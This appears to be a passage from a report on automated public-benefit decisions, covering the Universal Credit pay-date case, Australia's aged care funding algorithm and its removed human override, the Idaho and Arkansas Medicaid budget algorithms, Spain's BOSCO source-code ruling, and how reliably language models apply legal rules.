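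This cost her money because working parents could earn a certain amount each month before the benefit fell. Suppose that amount is 200 pounds and the benefit falls by 63 pence for every pound earned above it. A mother who earns 1,000 pounds a month normally loses 504 pounds of benefit each month, or 1,008 over two months. If two months' salaries fall into one period, she loses 1,134 pounds in that period and nothing in the other. She is 126 pounds worse off because she has no earnings to set against the second period's 200 pounds.

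Johnson and three other single mothers challenged the rule. The Department for Work and Pensions argued that an exception would be costly and undermine the automated design. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted the department's reading of the regulations but held that the department's refusal to solve the problem was irrational. New regulations that November allowed officials to move a monthly salary into a different period.

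The ruling was narrow, and in 2021 the same court rejected a challenge by a woman whose four-weekly wages also fitted badly into monthly periods. So courts will sometimes reject the cost of reprogramming as an excuse, but they give governments wide discretion. Comparing the code with the regulations would not have exposed Johnson's problem, because the assumption that a month's wages arrive within a month was in the regulations themselves.

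### Finding the cases afterwards

With an explicit rule, an agency can identify exactly when an error began. Cancellations under section 42AF(2) became unlawful on 8 April 2022, and the department could list those made between then and 4 July 2024. It should be similarly easy to find the paydays that caused Johnson's problem, since a program can search for periods with two monthly salaries next to periods with none.

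Income apportionment also followed a simple formula. But as with Robodebt, Services Australia could not search its records by the method used to calculate each debt, so it could not tell which debts income apportionment had affected without opening each file.

Recalculation is harder still, because it may require facts that the old rule ignored. Services Australia sampled 970 debts involving wages and found that 614 relied on apportionment. It had enough evidence to recalculate only 410 of these. The debt fell in 264 cases, by an average of 194 dollars, and rose in 119. Only about 5% of the recalculations used information about the exact days of work.

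Nobody knew what an official would have decided about the cancelled payments. The department chose to compensate only people whose payments would have continued under a lawful decision. By December 2025 it had paid 604 people an average of about 1,445 dollars. The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged the process unfair because people who disagreed, or had suffered further losses, had to find old evidence to make up for the agencies' mistake.

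### Outdated law in a language model

A language model cannot learn about an amendment from training data collected before the amendment was made. Even if the data includes the heating grant's new limit of 1,500 euros, many more pages may mention the old one. Agencies can address this by putting the current rule in the prompt, but someone still has to update the prompt when the rule changes, just as someone had to update the software.

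Many agencies would use *retrieval* instead, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. But the old and new versions of section 42AF(2) differ in very few words, so a search based on similarity of meaning may rank the repealed version as high as the current one. Manuals can also be out of date. Australian officials had not revised their guidance after the amendment, and a model that used it could have repeated their mistake.

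Commercial legal research tools have made this kind of error. For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked one which test US courts apply to abortion restrictions. It gave the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The example dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better, but even a better model cannot apply an amendment that is missing from both its training data and its prompt.

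A search can exclude repealed texts if each document has dates showing when it was in force. It must select the version that applied in the period the claim covers, which may not be the newest. If the city decides in August on a claim for May, it needs the limit of 1,400 euros that applied in May.

A language model can also start giving different answers when its supplier replaces it, even if the law has not changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 released three months apart. Asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. Those models are now out of date, but the study shows why an agency cannot assume that its old test results apply to a new version. Suppliers often let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, but they eventually withdraw it.

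The city can reduce these risks by rerunning a set of test cases whenever the law, the prompt, the documents or the model changes. A lawyer has to revise the expected answers after each amendment, or the city will repeat the Australian mistake of checking a system against outdated instructions. The city also needs to store the model version, the full prompt and the answer for every claim. It could then search for prompts that contained the old limit. If the outdated figure came from the model's training instead, the city would have to search the answers, which may not mention the limit.

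## Discretion and human override: Australia's aged care assessment tool

When the Australian Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the law on cancelled payments, it gave officials a choice, but the software had no step where they could make it. This resembles *fettering of discretion*, in which an official with a legal power to choose follows a fixed rule and stops considering individual cases. In Britain and Australia, a court can set aside a decision made this way, whether the rule is in a manual or a program.

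### When a rule ties an official's hands

Having a rule is not unlawful in itself. In the 1960s Britain's Board of Trade could pay grants towards new industrial equipment, but it refused them for items costing less than 25 pounds. British Oxygen had spent more than four million pounds on gas cylinders at about 20 pounds each. In 1970 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against the company. It held that the Board could keep its rule as long as it would listen to anyone with something new to say, and that the Board had listened to British Oxygen.

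Suppose the city's heating grant regulation said that officials "may" pay a household above the income limit if a refusal would cause hardship. A program would fetter that discretion if it refused everyone above the limit and closed the case. It would avoid this by refusing provisionally and referring anyone who claims hardship to an official who is free to approve the grant.

Claimants also need protection from officials. Dutch staff used their discretion to give girls smaller student grants on the grounds that girls could sew, and a fixed rule would have stopped them.

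A legislature can remove officials' discretion entirely, as Dutch judges long believed theirs had done with the childcare repayment rule. An official who then applies the rule without exception is obeying the law. The Australian government says its legislature has done the same with the aged care assessment tool, so the dispute is about what the law should be as well as whether officials have followed it.

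### From 622 questions to a funding level

Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for services such as nursing, personal care and cleaning for older Australians who live at home. Its eight ongoing funding levels initially ranged from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year, according to Trilogy Care's *Support at Home classifications 1-8*. An algorithm in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) sets a person's level, and a separate one sets their priority.

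An assessor visits or telephones the person and enters their answers in the tool. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate hearing this can take up to three hours in a complex case and that about 24% of assessments happen by phone. The assessor can use up to 11 clinically validated tests, for example of mobility, memory or depression. The tool also has free-text boxes that help the assessor write a support plan, but the algorithm does not read them.

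Kathy Eagar, a professor who researches aged care, told a Senate inquiry that only about 20% of the tool's 622 questions affect the result (Weisenberger, 2026, *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*). She also gave an example in which one point on the functional score made the difference between level 5, at about $41,000, and level 8, at about $80,000.

The algorithm has three layers, which assess first what the person can do, then how well their present help meets their needs, and finally any "compounding factors" that make the case more complicated than others like it. The first two layers are rules set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025. The third consists of regression equations, which give each factor a numerical weight estimated from data. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report by Australia's national auditor (ANAO), calls the algorithm "rules-based", but the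 third layer makes it partly a learned model, though one that an expert could inspect.

Joan, an invented applicant, is 84. The tool puts her at level 4, worth $29,696. Her husband provides most of her care, so her needs are fairly well met today, but he is about to have an operation and won't be able to lift her for months. The assessor types this into a free-text box and thinks Joan should have level 5, worth $39,697. Joan still gets level 4 if none of the scored questions covers the operation.

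An official called an assessment delegate then makes the legal decision. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026), delegates can return an assessment to the assessor, but they cannot give Joan a different ongoing level from the one the algorithm produced. When Senator David Pocock asked what delegates were for, an official said they were a "check and balance" who made sure assessors had filled in the tool properly. A delegate can therefore correct a wrong answer about Joan, but cannot change the level if the answers are correct and the algorithm still produces the wrong result.

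This gives assessors a reason to distort the answers. An assessor who is sure that Joan needs level 5 could record that her needs are already poorly met, much as Colorado's caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around wrong rules. The decision would then still depend on the assessor's judgement, but nobody could see or review that judgement.

### How the override disappeared

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that assessors could override the algorithm during the early trials, and that the department promised in early guidance that they would keep this power. Officials told the Senate that the decision to remove the power was "made by government" in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget.

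Emails and talking points that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law show how it announced the limits on overriding the algorithm. In mid-October 2025, officials settled talking points on the override, which started from the Aged Care Act's requirement that delegates classify people by the methods the Rules prescribe. The department scheduled a new assessment manual for 31 October, the day before the programme began. The manual limited overrides to residential care and short-term pathways, such as restorative and end-of-life care. For ongoing support at home, the assessor had to accept the algorithm's result.

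The talking points presented this as a clarification, but a list of expected questions in the same document included the blunter statement "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that the algorithm was based on data from more than 22,000 assessments and that assessors still used their judgement when filling in the tool. Assessors could not override a result for First Nations people either, but were to consider culturally appropriate tests. The department also planned to monitor overrides and raise any improper ones with the assessors' employers.

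The software still supports overrides. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026) explains how to override a result to move someone to restorative or end-of-life care. Joan's assessor cannot do the same for level 5 because, in the department's view, section 81-10 of the Rules does not allow it.

That position may have a weakness. An official wrote in an email that the Rules spell out the first two layers of the algorithm but not the regression equations in the third. If delegates must use methods that the Rules prescribe, an applicant could argue that an unpublished equation is not one of them. Whether this argument would succeed depends on how the Rules refer to the third layer, but it is stronger than arguing that the delegates' discretion was fettered, because that argument requires them to have discretion in the first place.

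### The case for consistency

The government mainly argues that the old system was unfair. An official told the Senate that people with similar needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors gave the highest of the four old funding levels to 20% to 25% of people overall, but to up to 60% in some parts of the country. About $4 billion in allocated funds was unspent, which the official took as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

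The regional gap is the stronger evidence. Needs differ between regions, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap. The unspent money is harder to interpret, since people may also leave funding unspent because no nurse or cleaner is available nearby.

When the budget is limited, an assessor who is generous to one person leaves less for the others, whom the assessor never meets. If assessors used an override mainly to raise funding, some of the old inconsistency would return.

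Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* answers that consistency is not the same as fairness, especially when the standard is hidden and people's needs do not fit its categories. It draws on Lipsky's argument that front-line workers need discretion because rules are always incomplete. For example, the algorithm treats Joan exactly like another woman with the same scores whose husband is well, which is consistent only if the operation should not count.

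The department also relies on its trials. In a three-month trial that began in April 2023, assessors completed 22,002 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data, mainly to judge whether they were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside funding decisions. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before using it to determine anyone's funding, and called the possibility of keeping a human decision-maker "an important consideration". It was not asked to judge whether the system would be good enough to do without one. The trial therefore supports using the algorithm as advice, but only weakly supports making its answer final.

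The department has since used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm. More data can improve the regression weights, but if the weights predict what past assessors recommended, the department cannot tell from the data whether those recommendations met people's needs. Aged Care Insite reports that no studies have examined how well the integrated assessments predict services and outcomes. It also warns that errors in the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them, although independent errors can also partly cancel out.

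### Reviews and investigations

People who disagree with their level have 28 days to apply to the department for an internal review. The department received 989 requests between the tool becoming mandatory and early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. The rise does not measure the tool's error rate, because a new programme with new funding levels would have produced more disputes anyway.

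Reviewers had finalised 606 of the requests, and Liao gives the outcome of 541:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

The June figures don't support Weisenberger's claim, based on an earlier figure of 13%, that when the algorithm says no, "it almost always stays no". Of the decisions that reviewers either upheld or changed, they changed 59%. The Rules presumably bind the reviewers too, so many of these changes must have come from correcting the answers. Such corrections would help someone whose assessor misjudged her mobility over the phone, but they would not help Joan.

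People with motor neurone disease, which can disable a person within months, had a different problem: the tool's results repeatedly failed to reflect how urgent their cases were. On 3 June the government announced a separate priority pathway for them. A single rule change could help this whole group, whereas an override is meant for people whose problems nobody has foreseen.

Around the start of July, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, against the votes of the governing Labor Party (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would let assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. An override that can only raise a result protects applicants but does not address the overspending that worries the government. The minister promised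 a different form of human oversight, and the government later added an escalation pathway for complex cases. Under this pathway, assessors can change what they enter, but the algorithm still sets the funding.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation and Oversight in Aged Care*, published on 26 October 2026, concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors had no authority to replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public could not tell how answers led to results. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One was to offer a route to review, explain automated decisions in plain language and publish the rules and algorithms behind them. The other was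 to have a body monitor and audit such decisions, which Australia's proposed laws on automation may also address.

The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box", but a year earlier an official had written that the algorithm was "not a black box model". The official meant that an expert who had the equations could follow them, while the Ombudsman meant that people outside the department did not have them. On 6 October the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. If they can, Joan's family could calculate which answers would have moved her to level 5.

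The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision if the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process. The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often people got wrong ones, so its case for an override rests on the principle that somebody must be able to act when a result is plainly wrong.

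In an interim report in November, a Senate committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care and for pushing people into hospitals and nursing homes too early, and it called for immediate legislation to allow overrides, according to Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*. Yesil, a doctor, adds that an override would not repair the scoring itself. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

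### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

An override helps only if officials use it in the right cases. The main worry is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite signs that it is wrong, or to overlook a problem because the computer has not flagged it. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed the research, much of it on doctors, and found that wrong advice from decision software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. They also found that workload and time pressure could make the bias worse.

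However, officials do not always defer to software. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually wary.

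The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions at a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records.

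Michigan's officials, who let many of MiDAS's wrong fraud findings through, had far less information to work with. The two programmes differ too much for a clean comparison, but the contrast suggests that reviewers need information the software did not use. Joan's assessor has that information, and the delegate may have it too, in the free text, but lacks the authority to act on it.

Time is the other constraint on delegates. In October 2025, about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged care assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. If delegates have to get through that queue, the first task they would drop is reading the free text in every file. They would then approve nearly everything, despite having the formal power to override.

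Overrides can also bring back bias. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score when deciding on bail, but judges could override the recommendation that came with it. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation of leniency for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. An agency that restores the override should therefore record each use and the reason for it, and compare how different assessors and regions use it. Australia's software already prompts assessors for a reason when they override a result.

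### Would a language model restore judgement?

A language model could read the free-text box, connect the husband's operation with Joan's need for lifting, and apply a term such as "clinically inappropriate" to her case without anyone first reducing it to a score. Supporters can fairly argue that this removes the old technical reason for ignoring information that does not fit a menu option. The model would also be cheap enough to use for everyone in the queue.

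Joan stays at level 4 because the Rules require the delegate to accept the algorithm's result, not because the algorithm cannot read. Under section 81-10, the delegate would still have to accept that result even if a language model recommended level 5. If Parliament restored the discretion, it would belong to a delegate, who would have to consider what is relevant to Joan, listen to her objections and answer for the decision.

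Flexible output does not meet these requirements by itself. A model may give Joan level 5 and a neighbour in the same position level 4 because the neighbour's assessor writes in clipped phrases, or because the model sampled a different token. The government found the same kind of unjustified variation in the old system. Using a language model does not prevent fettering either. If the prompt includes the instruction "never go above the calculated level", the model may apply it as rigidly as a rule-based program would. And if the delegate accepts every recommendation without reading it, nobody has exercised the discretion.

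A defender of the language model can reply that human assessors also vary for bad reasons, and the figures from the old system support this. An agency could test the model by changing one detail at a time in invented files. Removing the husband's operation from the file should change the recommendation, but changing only the spelling or the applicant's name should not. Running the same test on human assessors would show whether they vary more than the model. A good result would justify using the model's advice but would not give the model legal authority to decide.

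Officials would still have to notice when that advice is wrong, and fluent text may make this harder. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) tested management consultants on a business problem designed so that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would tend to get it wrong. Details in interview notes contradicted the answer suggested by a spreadsheet. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those without it. The consultants were not officials, and current models are much better, but reviewers may also stop checking for mistakes if they rarely find any.

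In a more modest use, the published rules would still set the funding level, and the language model would search the free text for cases like Joan's, which a delegate could then consider under the new review route. Delegates would also need to read a random sample of the files the model did not flag. Otherwise the applicants it missed would be no better off than they are now, and the agency would not know how many there were.

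## Reasons, source code and appeals: how people challenged rule-based decisions

Before Joan's family can dispute her level of aged care funding, they need to know how the department arrived at it. Like anyone challenging an automated decision, they start by looking for the reasons in the notice. They may then need the rule itself, an expert to test it, and an appeal body with the power to change the result. If the rule is wrong, everyone else it affected needs a remedy too.

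### A housing payment of 650 pounds

People on Universal Credit, the British benefit in the Johnson case, get a monthly online statement showing what they will be paid. Suppose Grace lives with her young daughter and pays 740 pounds a month in rent, but her statement lists only 650 pounds for housing. The software may have missed her daughter and applied a limit of 650 pounds for someone living alone. Or it may have started from the full rent and taken off 90 pounds as a contribution from her grown-up son, who is still on record at her address. Grace can correct the first mistake with her daughter's birth certificate and the second with proof that her son has moved out, but she can't tell from the figure of 650 pounds which to send.

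The software needed a household size, a rent limit and any deductions to calculate the figure of 650, so the Department for Work and Pensions could print these on the statement. Child Poverty Action Group's *You Reap What You Code* (2023) assesses Universal Credit's online system against the rule of law and lists several breaches of transparency and at least one of lawfulness. One of its complaints is that claimants get too little explanation of how the department calculated their award.

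British law lets claimants request written reasons within a month if the decision came without any. This helps people who already suspect a mistake, but Grace may assume that 650 pounds is what the law allows and not ask. A language model could turn the software's entries into a readable letter. If it wrote the reasons without those entries, Grace might dispute a calculation that nobody had made.

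### Idaho's three letters

In July 2011 Idaho cut the budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities, who use money from Medicaid to pay for support at home instead of living in an institution. Some of them sued in January 2012, and the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a class action for everyone in the programme, about 3,600 people. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state's software set a budget. An assessor recorded what help the person needed, and each answer added or subtracted a fixed number of dollars. One woman's calculation for 2011–12 included these lines:

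```
Starting amount       24,476.75
Age                   -3,190.68
Living situation      +8,881.87
```

The state enclosed a copy of the calculation with its letter, but the court found that recipients still found it very difficult to work out why their budgets had fallen. A calculation for one year does not explain a change from the year before. Software can compare the entries from two years and list the differences, and Arkansas began sending people such lists after a similar lawsuit. But only the assessor can explain why she now thinks a recipient can dress without help.

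The court rejected three versions of Idaho's letter. A federal appeals court agreed about the first, ruling that the notice must contain the reasons for the intended action (summarised in Willamette Law Online, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015). In the third version, an assessor could tick a box saying she had "observed or verified" a change without naming her source. The judge suggested separate boxes for observing and verifying, with a compulsory explanation next to the second.

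European law also requires reasons that a person can use. An Austrian customer was refused a phone contract of 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer had a right to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. The case involved private companies, but the data protection regulation the court applied also covers public agencies.

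### Trade secrets, copyright and security

Proper reasons let Grace check the facts the software used, but she or her adviser has to see the rule itself to find out whether it is right.

Idaho refused to disclose its formula for setting disability budgets, claiming it was a "trade secret", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong* by the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group whose lawyers represent the claimants. The state has no competitors in setting these budgets, and the argument failed. An injunction required the state to let people copy the documents it had used to calculate their budgets, and a later settlement also gave the public access to the formula.

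Copyright was a more serious obstacle. Idaho's assessors scored people with a commercial questionnaire of about 20 pages and then copied the scores onto worksheets by hand. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Claimants could look at the questions and answers but not copy them or use them at an appeal hearing. The publisher feared that copies would reduce its sales and that people would rehearse their answers. The judge found that the ban made scoring mistakes impossible to prove and ordered the state to let claimants present the disputed pages. A confidentiality order could protect the publisher.

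In Spain, the dispute was over source code. The ministry responsible for energy uses a program called BOSCO to check whether an applicant qualifies for a discount on electricity bills as a "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable" consumer. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, suspected that BOSCO was rejecting people who qualified, including some widowed pensioners and large families. Large families were then entitled to the discount whatever their income, so refusing them because the program lacked their income data would have been unlawful.

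Civio requested the code in 2018. The ministry refused on intellectual property grounds, which Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) calls an excuse. Spain's transparency council accepted those grounds and let the ministry keep the code secret. Two lower courts agreed, adding that publication could endanger security.

On 11 September 2025, the Supreme Court weighed the competing interests, ruled for Civio and ordered access to the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). The court treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration. Copyright and security can limit this right, but an agency has to show that they outweigh it in the particular case. On security, the court reasoned that outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses and help to repair them.

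BOSCO's code is valuable to Civio because it can be compared with the regulation that sets out who qualifies. A programmer working with a lawyer can check the code against the regulation condition by condition. Seeing the code is less useful where no regulation supplies the numbers. No statute explains why Idaho subtracted $3,190.68 for the woman's age, so someone who reads that line in the program will learn only that the state did so.

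In May 2017, the Dutch Council of State ruled on a challenge by environmental groups to permits for livestock farms. Officials had relied on AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or road will add to protected nature areas. Even if AERIUS were coded perfectly, a bad assumption about how far ammonia drifts could make its results wrong. The court held that the government must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in full, in good time and without waiting for a request, because otherwise the groups could not argue on equal terms with officials. In Idaho, this standard would have covered the records the state used to derive its dollar amounts. Those records turned out to be the weakest part of the system.

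### What the experts found

To build the budget tool, Idaho's analysts started with the records of 3,512 people. They threw out about 1,300 records because they were plainly wrong. Many of the rest lacked cost data or had identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one showed a budget of 24 million dollars. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original. One region of the state was clearly underrepresented.

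The state replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically significant result. That many can be enough, but only if the missing people resemble those who remain, and the gap in one region was a reason to doubt that they did. The judge thought that so many known errors suggested there were others not yet found, and that quality control was poor.

The state's managers expected the tool to give 10% to 15% of people too little, but they had never checked how many people actually got too little. They also knew they should recalculate the tool every year but had not. Before the state abolished human reconsideration of the tool's figures, staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People who were content with their budgets presumably did not ask for reconsideration, so 62% is not the tool's error rate. In 2016 the court concluded that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily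 deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. It ordered the state to draw up a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly.

In Arkansas, an expert found a fault in the state's system for allocating home care by working through one person's case. Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours of home care a disabled or elderly person on Medicaid should get. After that, nurses asked each person more than 280 questions, and an algorithm used about 60 of the answers to sort people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. Her care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

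A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of the people in the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. *ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas handout for claimants, reports that senior officials testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in their department who could. The department had also lost the data it had used to set the hours for each group.

Legal Aid sued in federal court in 2016. Its lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked a witness to take the assessment of one claimant, Ethel Jacobs, and work out which group she belonged in. The witness was Brant Fries, who had led the design of this family of assessment tools. Fries went through her answers, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The state restored her hours. Lecher reports two separate faults:

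| Condition | What happened | Who was affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | The software vendor used a version of the algorithm that left diabetes out | About 19% of beneficiaries were worse off | Fries denied that it was an error, since New York uses the same version |
| Cerebral palsy | The vendor coded the condition wrongly | Hundreds of people, most of whom got too few hours | The vendor admitted an error |

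Fries could tell that the software was faulty without reading the vendor's code, because he had Jacobs's answers and knew the rule the software was supposed to apply. That rule assigns each set of answers to only one group, so a single mismatch meant the software was wrong, probably for everyone whose answers took the same path.

An expert could not check a language model this way, because nobody can work out on paper which answer its weights should produce. The expert could still show that the answer for Jacobs was legally wrong, but would need access to the model and the agency's stored prompts to find out whether other people with diabetes had also received wrong answers.

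### Who can use published code?

Fries accepts that most people cannot easily understand the Arkansas algorithm but does not see this as a problem. "My washing machine isn't simple", he told Lecher, arguing that at some point people have to trust that experts chose a sensible method. He has a point about claimants, since the algorithm fills about 16 pages and a service coordinator in Idaho testified that most of her clients could not even read the budget letter. Publishing code would not have helped them directly.

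But the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes come out clean, while neither Dobbs nor the nurse who told her about the 32 hours could tell whether that figure was correct. Dobbs needed somebody else to check it, as consumer groups check washing machines, and that person needed to see the rule.

After the disclosure in Arkansas, Legal Aid ran workshops across the state and produced a handout listing conditions and tasks that affected the result, such as pressure sores, weight loss and help with eating. Claimants could then check their own assessments for these items and dispute answers the nurse had recorded wrongly. Disclosing such a list can also teach people which answers to exaggerate, which is a real drawback, but a nurse can compare the answers with medical records and watch how the person moves.

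Few claimants have an advocate with enough time to find errors in these systems. De Liban told the court that exposing the error in Jacobs's case had taken hundreds of hours and thousands of dollars. In Idaho, the court awarded the claimants' lawyers 400,234 dollars for four years of work, which included investigating the budget tool. Published code is therefore most useful where legal aid or a group like Civio can pay someone to examine it. Notices still have to give reasons, because Grace needs to know about the 90 pounds whether or not anyone reads the code for Universal Credit.

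### Nine successful appeals out of 196

An appeal is the cheapest way to correct a decision, but it did little to help people in either state. Lecher reports that, by De Liban's count, 196 people had appealed in Arkansas at one point and nine had won. Most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who argued about procedure. The coding errors may have affected some of those who lost, but neither they nor the hearing officers knew about them.

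In Idaho, hearing officers could send a case back but could not change a budget. Before a hearing, a manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase that no regulation defined. Managers gave no reasons when they turned people down. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the state paid nobody specifically to help with appeals. When a lawyer asked a manager how the department made sure that a person without family or an advocate could appeal, she answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

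The court ordered Idaho to define "health and safety" in writing. It also required a plan to give every participant a competent helper before the state confirmed a cut. These measures help people show that their needs are greater than the assessor recorded, but they do not let a hearing officer rule that the formula is wrong for everybody. According to the ACLU's Richard Eppink, officials who heard appeals said they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question it. Australians who ask for a review of their aged care level have much the same problem.

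A court can examine the formula itself, provided people can bring their case in time. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, the Arkansas Supreme Court let claimants challenge the algorithm without first going through the department's own appeals. The claimants alleged that the switch from nurses to the algorithm had cut their care hours by 43% on average.

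### A remedy for everyone

After the cerebral palsy error came to light, some Arkansas officials suggested in emails that people who had not appealed had given up their right to fight the cuts. Lecher quotes another official's reply that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do". People could not have appealed against a coding error that the department had missed. Because the error was tied to a diagnosis, the department could have found those at risk by searching its assessments, without waiting for complaints.

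The federal lawsuit over the algorithm led to better notices, but the state then resumed using the algorithm and cut Dobbs's hours a second time. Legal Aid then sued in state court over how the Arkansas Department of Human Services had adopted the algorithm. According to the department, the judge ruled on 14 May 2018 that its public notice had not explained the nature and significance of the change. The ruling barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly.

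The department passed an emergency rule and carried on. The judge held it in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding five to two in April 2019, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The department could not go back to the nurses either, because the federal Medicaid agency refused to approve what it called "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion".

Arkansas eventually replaced the algorithm with a new system that also used algorithms. The new system found 30% of the people in the programme ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' lawyer. For many of them, care stopped before they could appeal. A ruling about public notice cannot settle how much care a state should pay for. Upturn, a research group that advises advocates on these systems, therefore recommends treating care algorithms as political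 tools and making challenges to them part of wider campaigns for care.

Idaho's claimants got stronger protection. The injunction covered the whole class, and the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare promises in *About the KW Lawsuit* that nobody's budget will fall below the highest level they have received since July 2011 until a new method is ready. The state agreed in a settlement to develop that method and hoped to finish by 2019, but it missed that date and a later court deadline of June 2022.

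Part of the delay came from another secret manual. For the new method, Idaho chose a commercial assessment called the SIS-A, whose publisher would not let claimants see the user's manual. In 2023 a judge ruled that withholding it throughout the process, and above all during appeals, "defies logic". The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to look for another assessment. In March 2025 the court held the department in contempt, mainly because it had decided on its own to delay the launch. But in its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho did not blame the department for choosing the SIS-A. A working group that included the claimants' own lawyers had reviewed the options, and nobody seems to have foreseen the problem with the manual. By January 2026 the department was back to "square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's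 *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

An agency that buys a language model can have the same problem if its supplier treats the instructions, test results or records of past answers as confidential. It would cost the agency less to settle, before signing the contract, what a claimant's lawyer and expert may see than to find out during an appeal.

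## How reliably language models apply legal rules and explain the result

Brant Fries could work through one woman's answers on paper and show that Arkansas's care software was wrong. Nobody can work through a language model's weights that way, so researchers test the model on cases whose answers they already know and count how many it gets right. Scores have risen quickly but vary widely with how researchers set the task.

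### Tax sums and benefit interviews

The most widely used test in tax law is SARA, a set of 376 short cases under US federal law, published in 2020. A typical case gives Alice's pay for 2017, the date she married Bob and the fact that they file separate tax returns. In 100 of the cases, the model has to calculate how much tax somebody owes. In the rest, it has to judge whether a statement about the case follows from the statute. Researchers usually put the statute in the prompt, so the model does not need to have memorized it.

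Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, calculated the exact tax in only 10% of cases. On the same cases, the newer GPT-5.1 was correct 82% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 81%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 95% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with about half for guessing.

Benefit offices rarely have all the facts about a household at the start. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called BeNYfits, which uses the eligibility rules of 82 programmes in New York City, from tax credits to a subsidy for air conditioners. The model being tested has to interview a member of the public, played by a second language model, decide when it has enough information, and determine which programmes the household qualifies for.

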